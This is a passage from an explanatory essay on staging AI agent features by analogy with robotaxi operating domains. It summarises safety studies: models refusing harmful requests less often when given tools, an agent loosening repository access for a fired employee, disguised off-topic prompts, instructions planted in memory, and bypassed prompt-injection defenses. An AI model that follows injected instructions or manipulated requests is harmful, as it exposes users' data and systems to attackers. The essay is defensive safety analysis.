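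Nobody appears to have published what share of robotaxi failures require a combination of conditions. At least two of Waymo's first six recalls involved a pair of driving conditions, one flooded lanes on fast roads and the other construction zones on freeways. That matches the one-third share in NASA's data and makes it hard to argue that driving conditions rarely interact, though six recalls are far too few to establish a rate.

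### Using dependencies to cut the number of scenarios

Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021), in *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*, propose a way to choose how large the groups in a covering array should be. It has four main steps:

1. List the kinds of condition in the ODD and the possible values of each.
2. Decide which conditions affect each other.
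3. Find the largest group of conditions that do.
4. Build a covering array for groups of that size.

In their small example, weather has four values, and road condition and time of day have three each, which makes 36 combinations. Weather affects the road, since rain leaves puddles, but neither affects the time of day. The largest group of dependent dimensions is therefore a pair, and 12 combinations are enough to cover every pair of values.

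They then applied the method to 12 kinds of conditions from an ISO safety standard. These conditions can combine into about 170 billion operating environments.

| What the tests cover | Operating environments |
|---|---|
| Every pair | 266 |
| Every group of three | 4,032 |
| Every group of four | 55,075 |
| Every combination | 169,554,739,200 |

Madala and colleagues also tried the approach in a simulator. Another vehicle cut in front of a car with lane keeping and cruise control, and the researchers varied five things, including the distance at which the car started. Running every combination took 640 tests and produced 63 collisions, while covering every pair of values took 80 tests and produced 10. Both sets of tests led the researchers to the same two causes.

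Neither cause in that experiment was an interaction. The car crashed whenever it started at either of two particular distances, whatever the other four settings were. The researchers tried 16 distances, so 16 tests, one for each distance, would have found both causes. The experiment shows that the smaller set of tests can find simple failures, but it gives no evidence about failures that need a combination. Madala and colleagues note that nobody has verified whether the percentages found in other software apply to autonomous vehicles.

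The second step is also weak because two conditions can interact in their effect on the car even if neither affects the other. Rain doesn't make it dark or turn a street into a freeway, but a pedestrian may be invisible to a camera only when rain, darkness and high speed coincide. If the engineers test only pairs because those conditions don't cause one another, they may never test all three together. The flood recall described a two-factor failure, so testing pairs would have been enough to catch it if the engineers had listed both flooding and road speed.

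### Refusals with and without tools

AI researchers have measured how features affect safety, but usually by adding one feature or one bundle of features. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models that process images and text harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same.

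Each model answered the requests without tools and then again with four tools available. The tools could label an image, zoom in on it, read text in it, and run code on it. The researchers counted how often each model failed to refuse. The table shows the results for five of the models, averaged over three sets of requests.

| Model | Failed to refuse, no tools | Failed to refuse, four tools |
|---|---|---|
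| GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 38.7% | 51.3% |

All 11 models refused less often with tools. The rate at which they failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points, or 17.7% of its original level. The rate rose even more with Google's built-in equivalent of the researchers' harness, from 33.1% to 48.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the harness alone doesn't explain the effect.

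One possible explanation is that models lose track of the original request among the results of tool calls. Failures became more common as the number of calls increased, but this could partly be because models make fewer calls when they are going to refuse. Stronger evidence is that repeating the request and image just before the final answer made every model refuse more often.

The researchers also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate hardly changed, at 34.0% with one version and 34.2% with the other. So calling a tool seems to matter more than what the tool returns, at least for zooming. If other tools weaken refusals in the same way, adding a second tool may do less harm than adding the first. The researchers didn't measure every tool alone and in pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment.

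They did vary two things at once in a smaller experiment, running five models with and without tools and with either a short or a more structured prompt. Of the two, only the tools were a set of AI features.

| Prompt | No tools | Four tools |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| Structured | 22.1% | 26.3% |

Putting these four measurements into the interaction formula gives 26.3 − 25.8 − 22.1 + 22.0 = 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero given the margins of error. The result shows that measuring interactions this way is practical. A developer could run the same experiment with "memory" in place of "structured prompt".

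### Unsafe behavior by tool

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a more realistic set of tools: a web browser, a file system, a command shell, a way to run Python code, and a messaging tool. Seven models worked through 356 office tasks in a sandbox with copies of real web services. Some tasks included a simulated colleague or customer who tried to manipulate the agent.

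In tasks where the agent got far enough to face the risk, the rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 49% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 73% for o3-mini. The researchers also sorted the results by tool.

| Tool used in the task | Unsafe behavior |
|---|---|
| Web browser | 59–75%, depending on the model |
| Messaging | 45–70%, depending on the model |
| Files and code | Up to 73.8% |

These models are more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to current products. The rates are also probably too low for the models tested. In a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs, human reviewers judged 71.7% unsafe, while GPT-4.1, the judge in the main results, flagged 35.9%. The oracle problem can therefore change an agent's measured failure rate by a factor of two.

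The differences between tools are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. The browser and messaging tasks were different, so browsing may look worse because its tasks were harder. The agent also had all five tools available throughout, so the results don't show what would have happened without the browser.

Many of the tasks needed several tools, but reporting results one tool at a time hides their combined effect. In one task, an employee who had just been fired asked the agent to loosen the access rules of a company code repository, and GPT-4o did so. This failure required both messaging, which let the former employee make the request, and access to the repository's website, which let the agent make the change. A table with one row per tool can count it as a browser failure or a messaging failure, but can't show that it depended on both tools.

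### The missing experiment

Neither study crosses AI features with one another. Takehi and colleagues compared a whole bundle of tools with no tools, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues used mixed tasks but reported results for single tools.

Other recent experiments also isolate one factor. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models that can only discuss transferring money with models that have a tool to do it. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) measures whether an agent becomes less safe as its memory fills up over many tasks. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) comes closest to testing combinations, but its two levels of attack differ in how many channels the attacker controls, not in which features the agent has.

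No published study appears to switch several AI features on and off in one design and report their interactions, so nobody can say what share of AI failures needs a combination. The attacks on memory and browsing show that the share isn't zero, but researchers chose those attacks because they worked, so they don't show how large it is.

### Why some AI combinations are easier to test

The missing study would be easier to run for AI features than for driving conditions. An AI developer can switch features on or off at random for different accounts, so that the groups are otherwise alike. Waymo can't randomize the weather. It can compare wet nights with dry ones, but people also drive differently on wet nights, and fewer of them go out.

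Suppose a developer randomly assigns 320,000 accounts to the 32 possible sets of five features. To measure the interaction between one pair of features, it can combine the sets into four groups of 80,000 accounts, averaging over the other three features. If about one account in 1,000 has a harmful incident each month, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 0.22 incidents per 1,000 accounts. The developer would probably detect a combination that added 0.5 incidents per 1,000. It can regroup the same accounts to measure each of the other nine pairs.

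Random assignment works only for fairly common harms. If the base rate were one in 100,000, the standard error would be about twice the rate. It also misses interactions between accounts, like the one between Ann's phone and Bob's. A developer shouldn't turn on a combination for thousands of people to find out whether it leaks their data, so it should test dangerous combinations in a sandbox first.

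Sandbox tests are easy to repeat with different features. Vijayvargiya and colleagues package each task with its own files and websites, and they can reset the system within minutes. A full run of one model takes 24 to 30 hours on their three machines. Estimating the interaction between each pair of five tools requires running 16 sets of tools, which would take 16 to 20 days, or less with more machines. Sixteen sets are enough only if interactions among three or more tools are negligible. That isn't a safe assumption for data theft, so a developer worried about it should run all 32 sets.

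Driving engineers can add rain or darkness to a simulated trip, but simulated rain only approximates real rain. An AI developer can make the same change that users would get by removing a tool from the list that the harness sends to the model.

Saved logs are of limited use for testing a different set of features, because a developer can replay a log exactly only as long as the agent makes the same choices. If the original agent opened a web page at its third step and the new one has no browser, everything after that step may differ. The developer then has to run the agent again from that point, using a copy of every website and account as it was at the time. Simulated driving has the same problem when a car brakes where the original car didn't, because the recorded traffic behind it won't react.

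## Proposals for other units of AI expansion

AI features often fail the tests of a separable unit because they combine and some can replace others. Researchers and companies have proposed several other units that a developer could allow, test and withdraw. Most proposed them to make AI systems safer in general, not to plan the order of releases, but the units could also be used for staging.

| Unit | Example of one step | Hardest test to meet |
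|---|---|---|
| Application domain | Offer an assistant for hospital staff, then one for recruiters | Clear boundary |
| Data flow | Let calendar details go into emails to the people invited | Detection in use |
| Capped combination | Let an agent read websites and private files, but send nothing out | Clear boundary |
| Certified operating conditions | Let a care robot work in one more corridor | Separate testing |
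| Autonomy | Have a person check every tenth action instead of every action | Little interaction |

### Application domains

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed an ODD for AI systems in general. Trail of Bits published the proposal in March 2023, and it appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2026. Khlaaf argues that auditors usually test a model's general properties without saying where it will operate. A general model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risks this way. Her AI ODD has five categories:

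- application, such as health, law or finance;
- users, a broad category that also includes the people whose data went into the system and those who review its work;
- vector, the part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, source code or an interface;
- protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability;
- assets, such as data, money or computing power.

The assessor first chooses an application, then works through the categories looking for hazards that arise when they interact. One of Khlaaf's sample entries is a program that classifies skin cancers:

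| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The training data don't properly represent some groups of people |
| Trigger | Someone uses the classifier on non-white skin |
| Application | Human health |
| User | End user |
| Vector | Training data |
| Protected characteristic | Race |
| Asset | Data |
| Effect | A higher risk that the classifier misses a cancer |

The hazard comes from the combination, and a test on patients who resemble the training data wouldn't reveal it. Looking for such combinations takes a lot of work. Khlaaf lists 8 kinds of user, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset, which makes 1,064 combinations for a single application before the assessor considers any vectors. A covering array could include every pair of values in 152 combinations. Khlaaf's template rates the skin cancer hazard as critical and probable, but she leaves the method for estimating such likelihoods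 to other researchers, so an assessor can use her method to list interactions but not to measure them.

The five categories describe the context of use and don't list model features such as memory, browsing or code execution. The closest entries are "interface", under vector, and "tooling", under assets. If a hospital gave its assistant a web browser, the application, users and protected characteristics could all stay the same while the risk of prompt injection rose. California's driving permits have a similar gap, since a manufacturer can change its driving software without amending its permit.

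One objection is that a general assistant's uses have no natural boundaries. For example, a person who wants help with a letter to an insurer about cancer treatment is asking about health, law and money at once. Khlaaf replies by comparing AI to aviation, where regulators certify a particular design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks evaluators don't first need to work out how to assess a model for every conceivable task.

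Her reply works well for a hospital that builds an assistant on someone else's model, because the hospital chooses the application. It can test the assistant on its own tasks and shut it down without affecting anyone else's product. The reply works less well for a company that sells a general assistant, because a user can turn the assistant into a medical adviser with one question, whereas passengers can't change what a certified airliner is used for. To expand such a product one application at a time, the developer would have to make it refuse questions outside the approved applications.

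Applications can also interact if they share data. Suppose one assistant helps a user manage an illness and another helps the same user's employer plan promotions. They are separate as long as neither can read the other's memory, but if they share memory, the developer has to test them together.

### Whether models stay within a purpose

Many companies already try to confine a general model to one purpose by describing that purpose in its instructions. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works on 21 narrow assistants, including one for a bank and one for scheduling medical appointments, with written lists of allowed and forbidden behavior. The assistants received on-topic questions, off-topic exam questions, and the same exam questions disguised by another AI model as on-topic requests.

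The table shows the English results for the larger model tested from each of six open families, and for three leading closed models.

| Model | Accepted on-topic | Refused plain off-topic | Refused disguised off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
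| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 95.1% | 83.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best closed models stayed within their purpose fairly reliably, but most open models did so only when questions were not disguised. Mistral did best among the open models, but it refused more than a quarter of legitimate questions. The study's overall score, which combines the three columns, makes some models look better than they are. Qwen-3 scored 77.8 out of 100 even though it answered 71% of the disguised questions.

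The researchers tried two fixes that add a sentence after the user's question. One is a reminder to forget the text above and focus on the original instructions. With it, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions, up from 4.2%, and still accepted 98.3% of on-topic questions. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 accepted only 37% of on-topic questions, half as many as before. The other fix is a request to restate the question in its simplest form before responding, which removes some of the disguise. With this request, Phi-4 refused 75.1% of disguised questions, up from 27.8%, and GPT-5 refused 74.5%, up from 63.4%. Neither fix helped every model, so a developer would have to try both on its own model.

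A single failure also weakened later refusals. In one experiment, the researchers began the conversation with a disguised question that the model had previously accepted, then asked others. As a human resources assistant, Llama-3.3 normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but 53% after the first failure. Testing questions one at a time would miss this effect.

These models are more than a year old, and most of the off-topic questions were harmless. A bank's assistant that breaks its rules to answer a geography question might be stricter about a dangerous request. Lei and colleagues argue that a model that can't recognize obvious off-topic questions can't be trusted with more complicated rules. That seems likely for the weakest models, but the experiment doesn't test it.

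A newer test, *ScopeBench* (2026), measures whether agents acting on other people's systems stay within the scope the client has authorized. Models with very similar capability scores differed significantly in how well they did this, so a developer can't assume that a more capable model will stay in scope better. Because every task forces the agent to choose between reaching its goal and staying in scope, the violation rates are upper bounds for work that the agent could complete within the rules.

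Ordinary program code can enforce some boundaries more reliably than instructions to the model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety rules for an airline and retail assistant, a voice assistant in a car, and a medical records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), usually with a simple check. For example, the airline's system can reject any request to cancel a flight that has already departed. When the models got the rules only as instructions, in 20% to 78% of tasks they broke rules that code could have enforced. The checks prevented these violations without reducing the share of tasks the models completed. However, an AI model wrote the rules for the medical assistant, so the 74% figure may not apply to the rules a real hospital would choose.

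Application domains make better units of expansion when they also limit the assistant's tools and data, because code can enforce those limits more easily than limits on topic. For example, code can stop an airline assistant from canceling the wrong flight, but it can't easily tell whether a sentence is medical advice. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety benchmarks for agents and found only five with checkable rules for the agent's behavior across tasks, all for agents with a narrow purpose.

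### Data flows

A developer could also stage the movement of data between features, rather than the features themselves. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, develops this idea using the example of an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The agent can list events, change them and send email.

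1. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at noon the next day.
2. The agent sees that the user has a work meeting with Bob at noon and offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m. The user agrees.
3. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues about the change. The email reveals the private appointment.

All three tools worked as designed, and no attacker was involved. Without access to the calendar, the agent wouldn't have known about the appointment, and without email it couldn't have told anyone, so the risk comes entirely from combining the two. Removing either tool would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job. The developer needs to restrict only the flow of private details from the calendar into emails.

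To find such flows, Doshi and colleagues adapt a method from safety engineering. The developer lists the people the agent affects, what they value, and how the agent could cause them to lose it. Here the user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice. The developer then writes rules that a program can check and sorts them into four tiers:

| Tier | What the system does | Rule for the calendar agent |
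|---|---|---|
| Block | Prevents a flow | Don't put private details in an email to someone who isn't entitled to them |
| Require | Makes a flow happen | After every change, send one email to each person invited |
| Allow | Lets a flow go ahead without asking | Send the first notice of a change |
| Confirm | Asks the user | Ask before including private information |

The tiers can conflict. The strictest rule that the researchers consider would block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent has to list events to find a scheduling conflict and send email after it moves one, so it couldn't reschedule anything under this rule. They also suggest a better solution, which is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. The model could then tell Bob the new time but not the reason, which would no longer be in its context.

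A separate program, not the model, would enforce these rules by intercepting each tool call and checking it against them. The program needs labels for what each tool can do, whether its data are confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The researchers propose making these labels compulsory in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to tools.

They checked the design with Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic and searching for cases that break a rule. Alloy quickly found sequences of tool calls that leaked private data without the restrictions, but found none with them. The restricted agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people.

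Alloy proves this result only for sequences up to a length that the user sets. If the agent has four possible actions at each step and the limit is five steps, Alloy can check all 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences, but it would miss a leak that needs a sixth step. Doshi and colleagues also checked a small, simplified description of the agent, and they had not yet built the enforcement program for real agents.

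The labels matter even more, because if a tool labels the medical appointment as public, the email will reveal it even if every rule works correctly. A company can check the labels on its own tools, but it has less reason to trust those from an unknown supplier. A tool can also label an item "unsure", which makes the system prompt the user.

Data flows are easier to remove cleanly than features, since a developer can block one flow and leave both tools in service. But twenty tools have 380 possible one-way flows between pairs, and approved flows can form a chain. If data may go from the calendar to a notes file, and from the notes file to email, the appointment can still reach Bob. The researchers propose keeping private any information the agent derives from private data. This is hard to enforce once the model has read everything together and reworded it.

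They limit their proposal to narrow agents because they doubt that anyone can state precise safety requirements for a general one. Others are trying to cover general agents too. *Sapien* (2026) presents a rule-enforcing program for general-purpose assistants, which would suit products such as Muse. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) proposes controlling which source can determine each part of an action. For example, a user might ask an agent to copy tables from two PDFs and then report a problem in a particular software project. Under such a policy, the PDFs could supply the tables but couldn't change which project receives the report.

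### Caps on combinations

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits which abilities an agent may have at the same time. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change things or communicate externally.

The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers actions that change something without sending data out, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, for example from a person who approves its actions. Meta gives three examples of permitted pairs:

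| Agent | What it can do | What the developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Read websites and use the customer's private information | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't visit addresses it has made up |
| Research assistant | Read websites, fill in forms and send requests | The browser has none of the user's logins, and the agent gets little private information |
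| Internal programmer | Access and change the company's live systems | Filters remove material from untrusted authors |

The cap is simple to apply when a developer adds a feature, because it forbids only one of the eight possible combinations of the three properties. It also doesn't depend on recognizing attacks, which matters because attempts to recognize them keep failing. Willison (2025) describes in *Prompt injection* how researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. He called the cap the best practical advice then available.

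Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram marked all three pairs of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change things only where the result doesn't matter much to the user's security, such as in a sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

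Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent but its boundary less clear, because the developer now has to decide which systems are sensitive, and for whom. The police website that received Claude's false tip wasn't sensitive for the agent's user, but the tip could have wasted detectives' time. Meta's own research assistant can fill in forms on any website, so the rule would permit a similar mistake.

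The calendar agent also has a permitted pair of capabilities that can do harm. If it reads only events the user has entered, it has access to private data and email but no untrustworthy input, yet it can still reveal the appointment. Meta acknowledges that the rule, which is meant to guard against attackers, doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. A developer who used it as the only basis for staging would therefore approve the calendar agent without further tests.

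The rule's cap of two properties applies to each session, which Meta defines as starting with a fresh context, but an instruction planted in memory carries over into later sessions. A new session with private data and email but no web access appears to have only the permitted two properties. If a hostile page has already planted an instruction in memory, that instruction is untrustworthy input, and the agent has all three. The developer would have to treat memory as untrustworthy or prevent sessions that read outside text from writing to it.

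Meta allows an agent to switch from one pair to another during a session if the switch blocks the path of an attack. For instance, an agent could research a question on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyzes a monitor that makes such changes automatically. The monitor removes chosen tools, such as payments, when the agent first reads untrusted content, and restores them after a trusted input or in a new session. In one case, an agent leaks private data through its choice of which image to load. Removing image loading after the first untrusted email prevents the leak, while a list of approved sites does not.

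A monitor like this makes caps easy to withdraw or tighten, since it can remove a tool for part of a session instead of for every user. It would also interrupt a lot of useful work. For example, an agent that reads an emailed invoice could not pay it until the user stepped in.

### An operational design domain for an agent

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, stay closer to driving. They propose giving an agent a certified ODD and a fallback for when it leaves that domain. The ODD has five dimensions:

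- the physical layout;
- what the sensors can perceive;
- the situation, including the time of day and who is present;
- authorizations and policies;
- social rules, including privacy.

The first three resemble a robotaxi's conditions. The researchers added the last two because agents work inside institutions.

Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., bring water to anyone who needs it, and not disturb people who are resting. Three layers check the robot's plan at different times:

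1. Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the user layer checks the plan against the request and the home's rules. It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours.
2. Once the robot has information about its surroundings, the operational layer checks whether it is inside its ODD. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so the layer blocks that visit. The corridor to Room 12 is dim, so the robot may use it only below a set speed.
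3. While the robot is moving, the functional layer controls its motion. If a resident steps into the corridor, the robot waits.

If conditions get worse, the operational layer can reduce the robot's autonomy, restrict its actions, or bring it to a minimal risk condition, as a robotaxi must. A robot can usually stand still, but a software agent may not be able to stop safely. If it has canceled a customer's flight but hasn't booked the replacement, stopping leaves the customer without a ticket. The agent's developer would need to plan a fallback for each stage of the task.

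The architecture produces a number for the whole system. If each layer works 99% of the time, all three work together at least 97% of the time, because in the worst case their failures never overlap and add up to 3%. A more precise estimate takes account of how the layers depend on each other:

P(safe) = P(user layer works) × P(operational layer works, given that the user layer did) × P(functional layer works, given that both others did)

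With invented values of 0.99, 0.995 and 0.998, the product is 98.3%. If the middle value is actually 0.955, it falls to 94.4%. For an agent that carries out 10,000 tasks a day, the expected number of unsafe tasks rises from about 170 to about 560. A certificate based on these estimates is therefore only as reliable as the measurements. Consecutive steps by an agent also aren't independent trials, and if several layers use the same language model, one fault can make them fail together.

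Bensalem and colleagues describe changing conditions as an open problem. An agent's surroundings may stop resembling those in which the developer certified it, or the model may produce new kinds of plans. They want guarantees to weaken gradually as this happens instead of disappearing at once, which requires a way to measure how far one behavior is from another. Engineers can do this for speeds and distances, but nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of a plan written in words.

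A new model also invalidates the old estimates, so the developer can keep the layers and the ODD but has to measure the probabilities again with new runs. Waymo's school-bus fault, for example, came from a software release that changed how the cars behaved in conditions that were already approved. For an AI developer that replaces its model every few months, separate testing is expensive because the evidence about each added condition may be out of date before the developer adds the next one. The proposal is also theoretical and includes no experiment on a working agent.

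### Autonomy and reversibility

The same proposal includes another possible unit, an "autonomy envelope" with three settings: the level of autonomy, the actions and tools the agent may use, and how long it may work before a checkpoint. The researchers intend these settings to change with the agent's surroundings. A developer could also start by having a person review every action, then widen the envelope in steps as evidence accumulates.

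Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day. A checkpoint after every action requires 1,000 human reviews a day. A checkpoint after every 50 actions requires only 20, but an error at the start of a group could lead to 49 more actions before anyone sees it. The harness can count actions and shorten the interval immediately, so this kind of staging does well on detection and removal. But the count can be misleading, because a single action might run a program that deletes 500 files.

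Short runs also provide little evidence about long ones, because the number of possible sequences of tool calls grows quickly with the length of the run. Extending a run from two actions to ten adds many more sequences than adding one tool would, even though it leaves the list of features unchanged.

Developers could instead start with actions that a user can undo. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial equipment, lists reasons for rejecting an otherwise plausible action, which include concerns about reversibility, weak evidence, and a lack of authority. It evaluates individual recommendations and doesn't propose an order for releasing abilities, so staging by reversibility extends its approach.

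For the calendar agent, the first stage could include moving a meeting, which the user can reverse, and leave out sending an email, which they can't. Sorting actions this way is harder for an agent that controls a screen, because the effect of a click depends on the page. The labels that Doshi and colleagues propose, which distinguish tools that only read from tools that write, are a rough substitute. But fetching a page can leak a secret, which can't be undone, so a developer that began with read-only tools would still have to restrict which addresses the agent could open.
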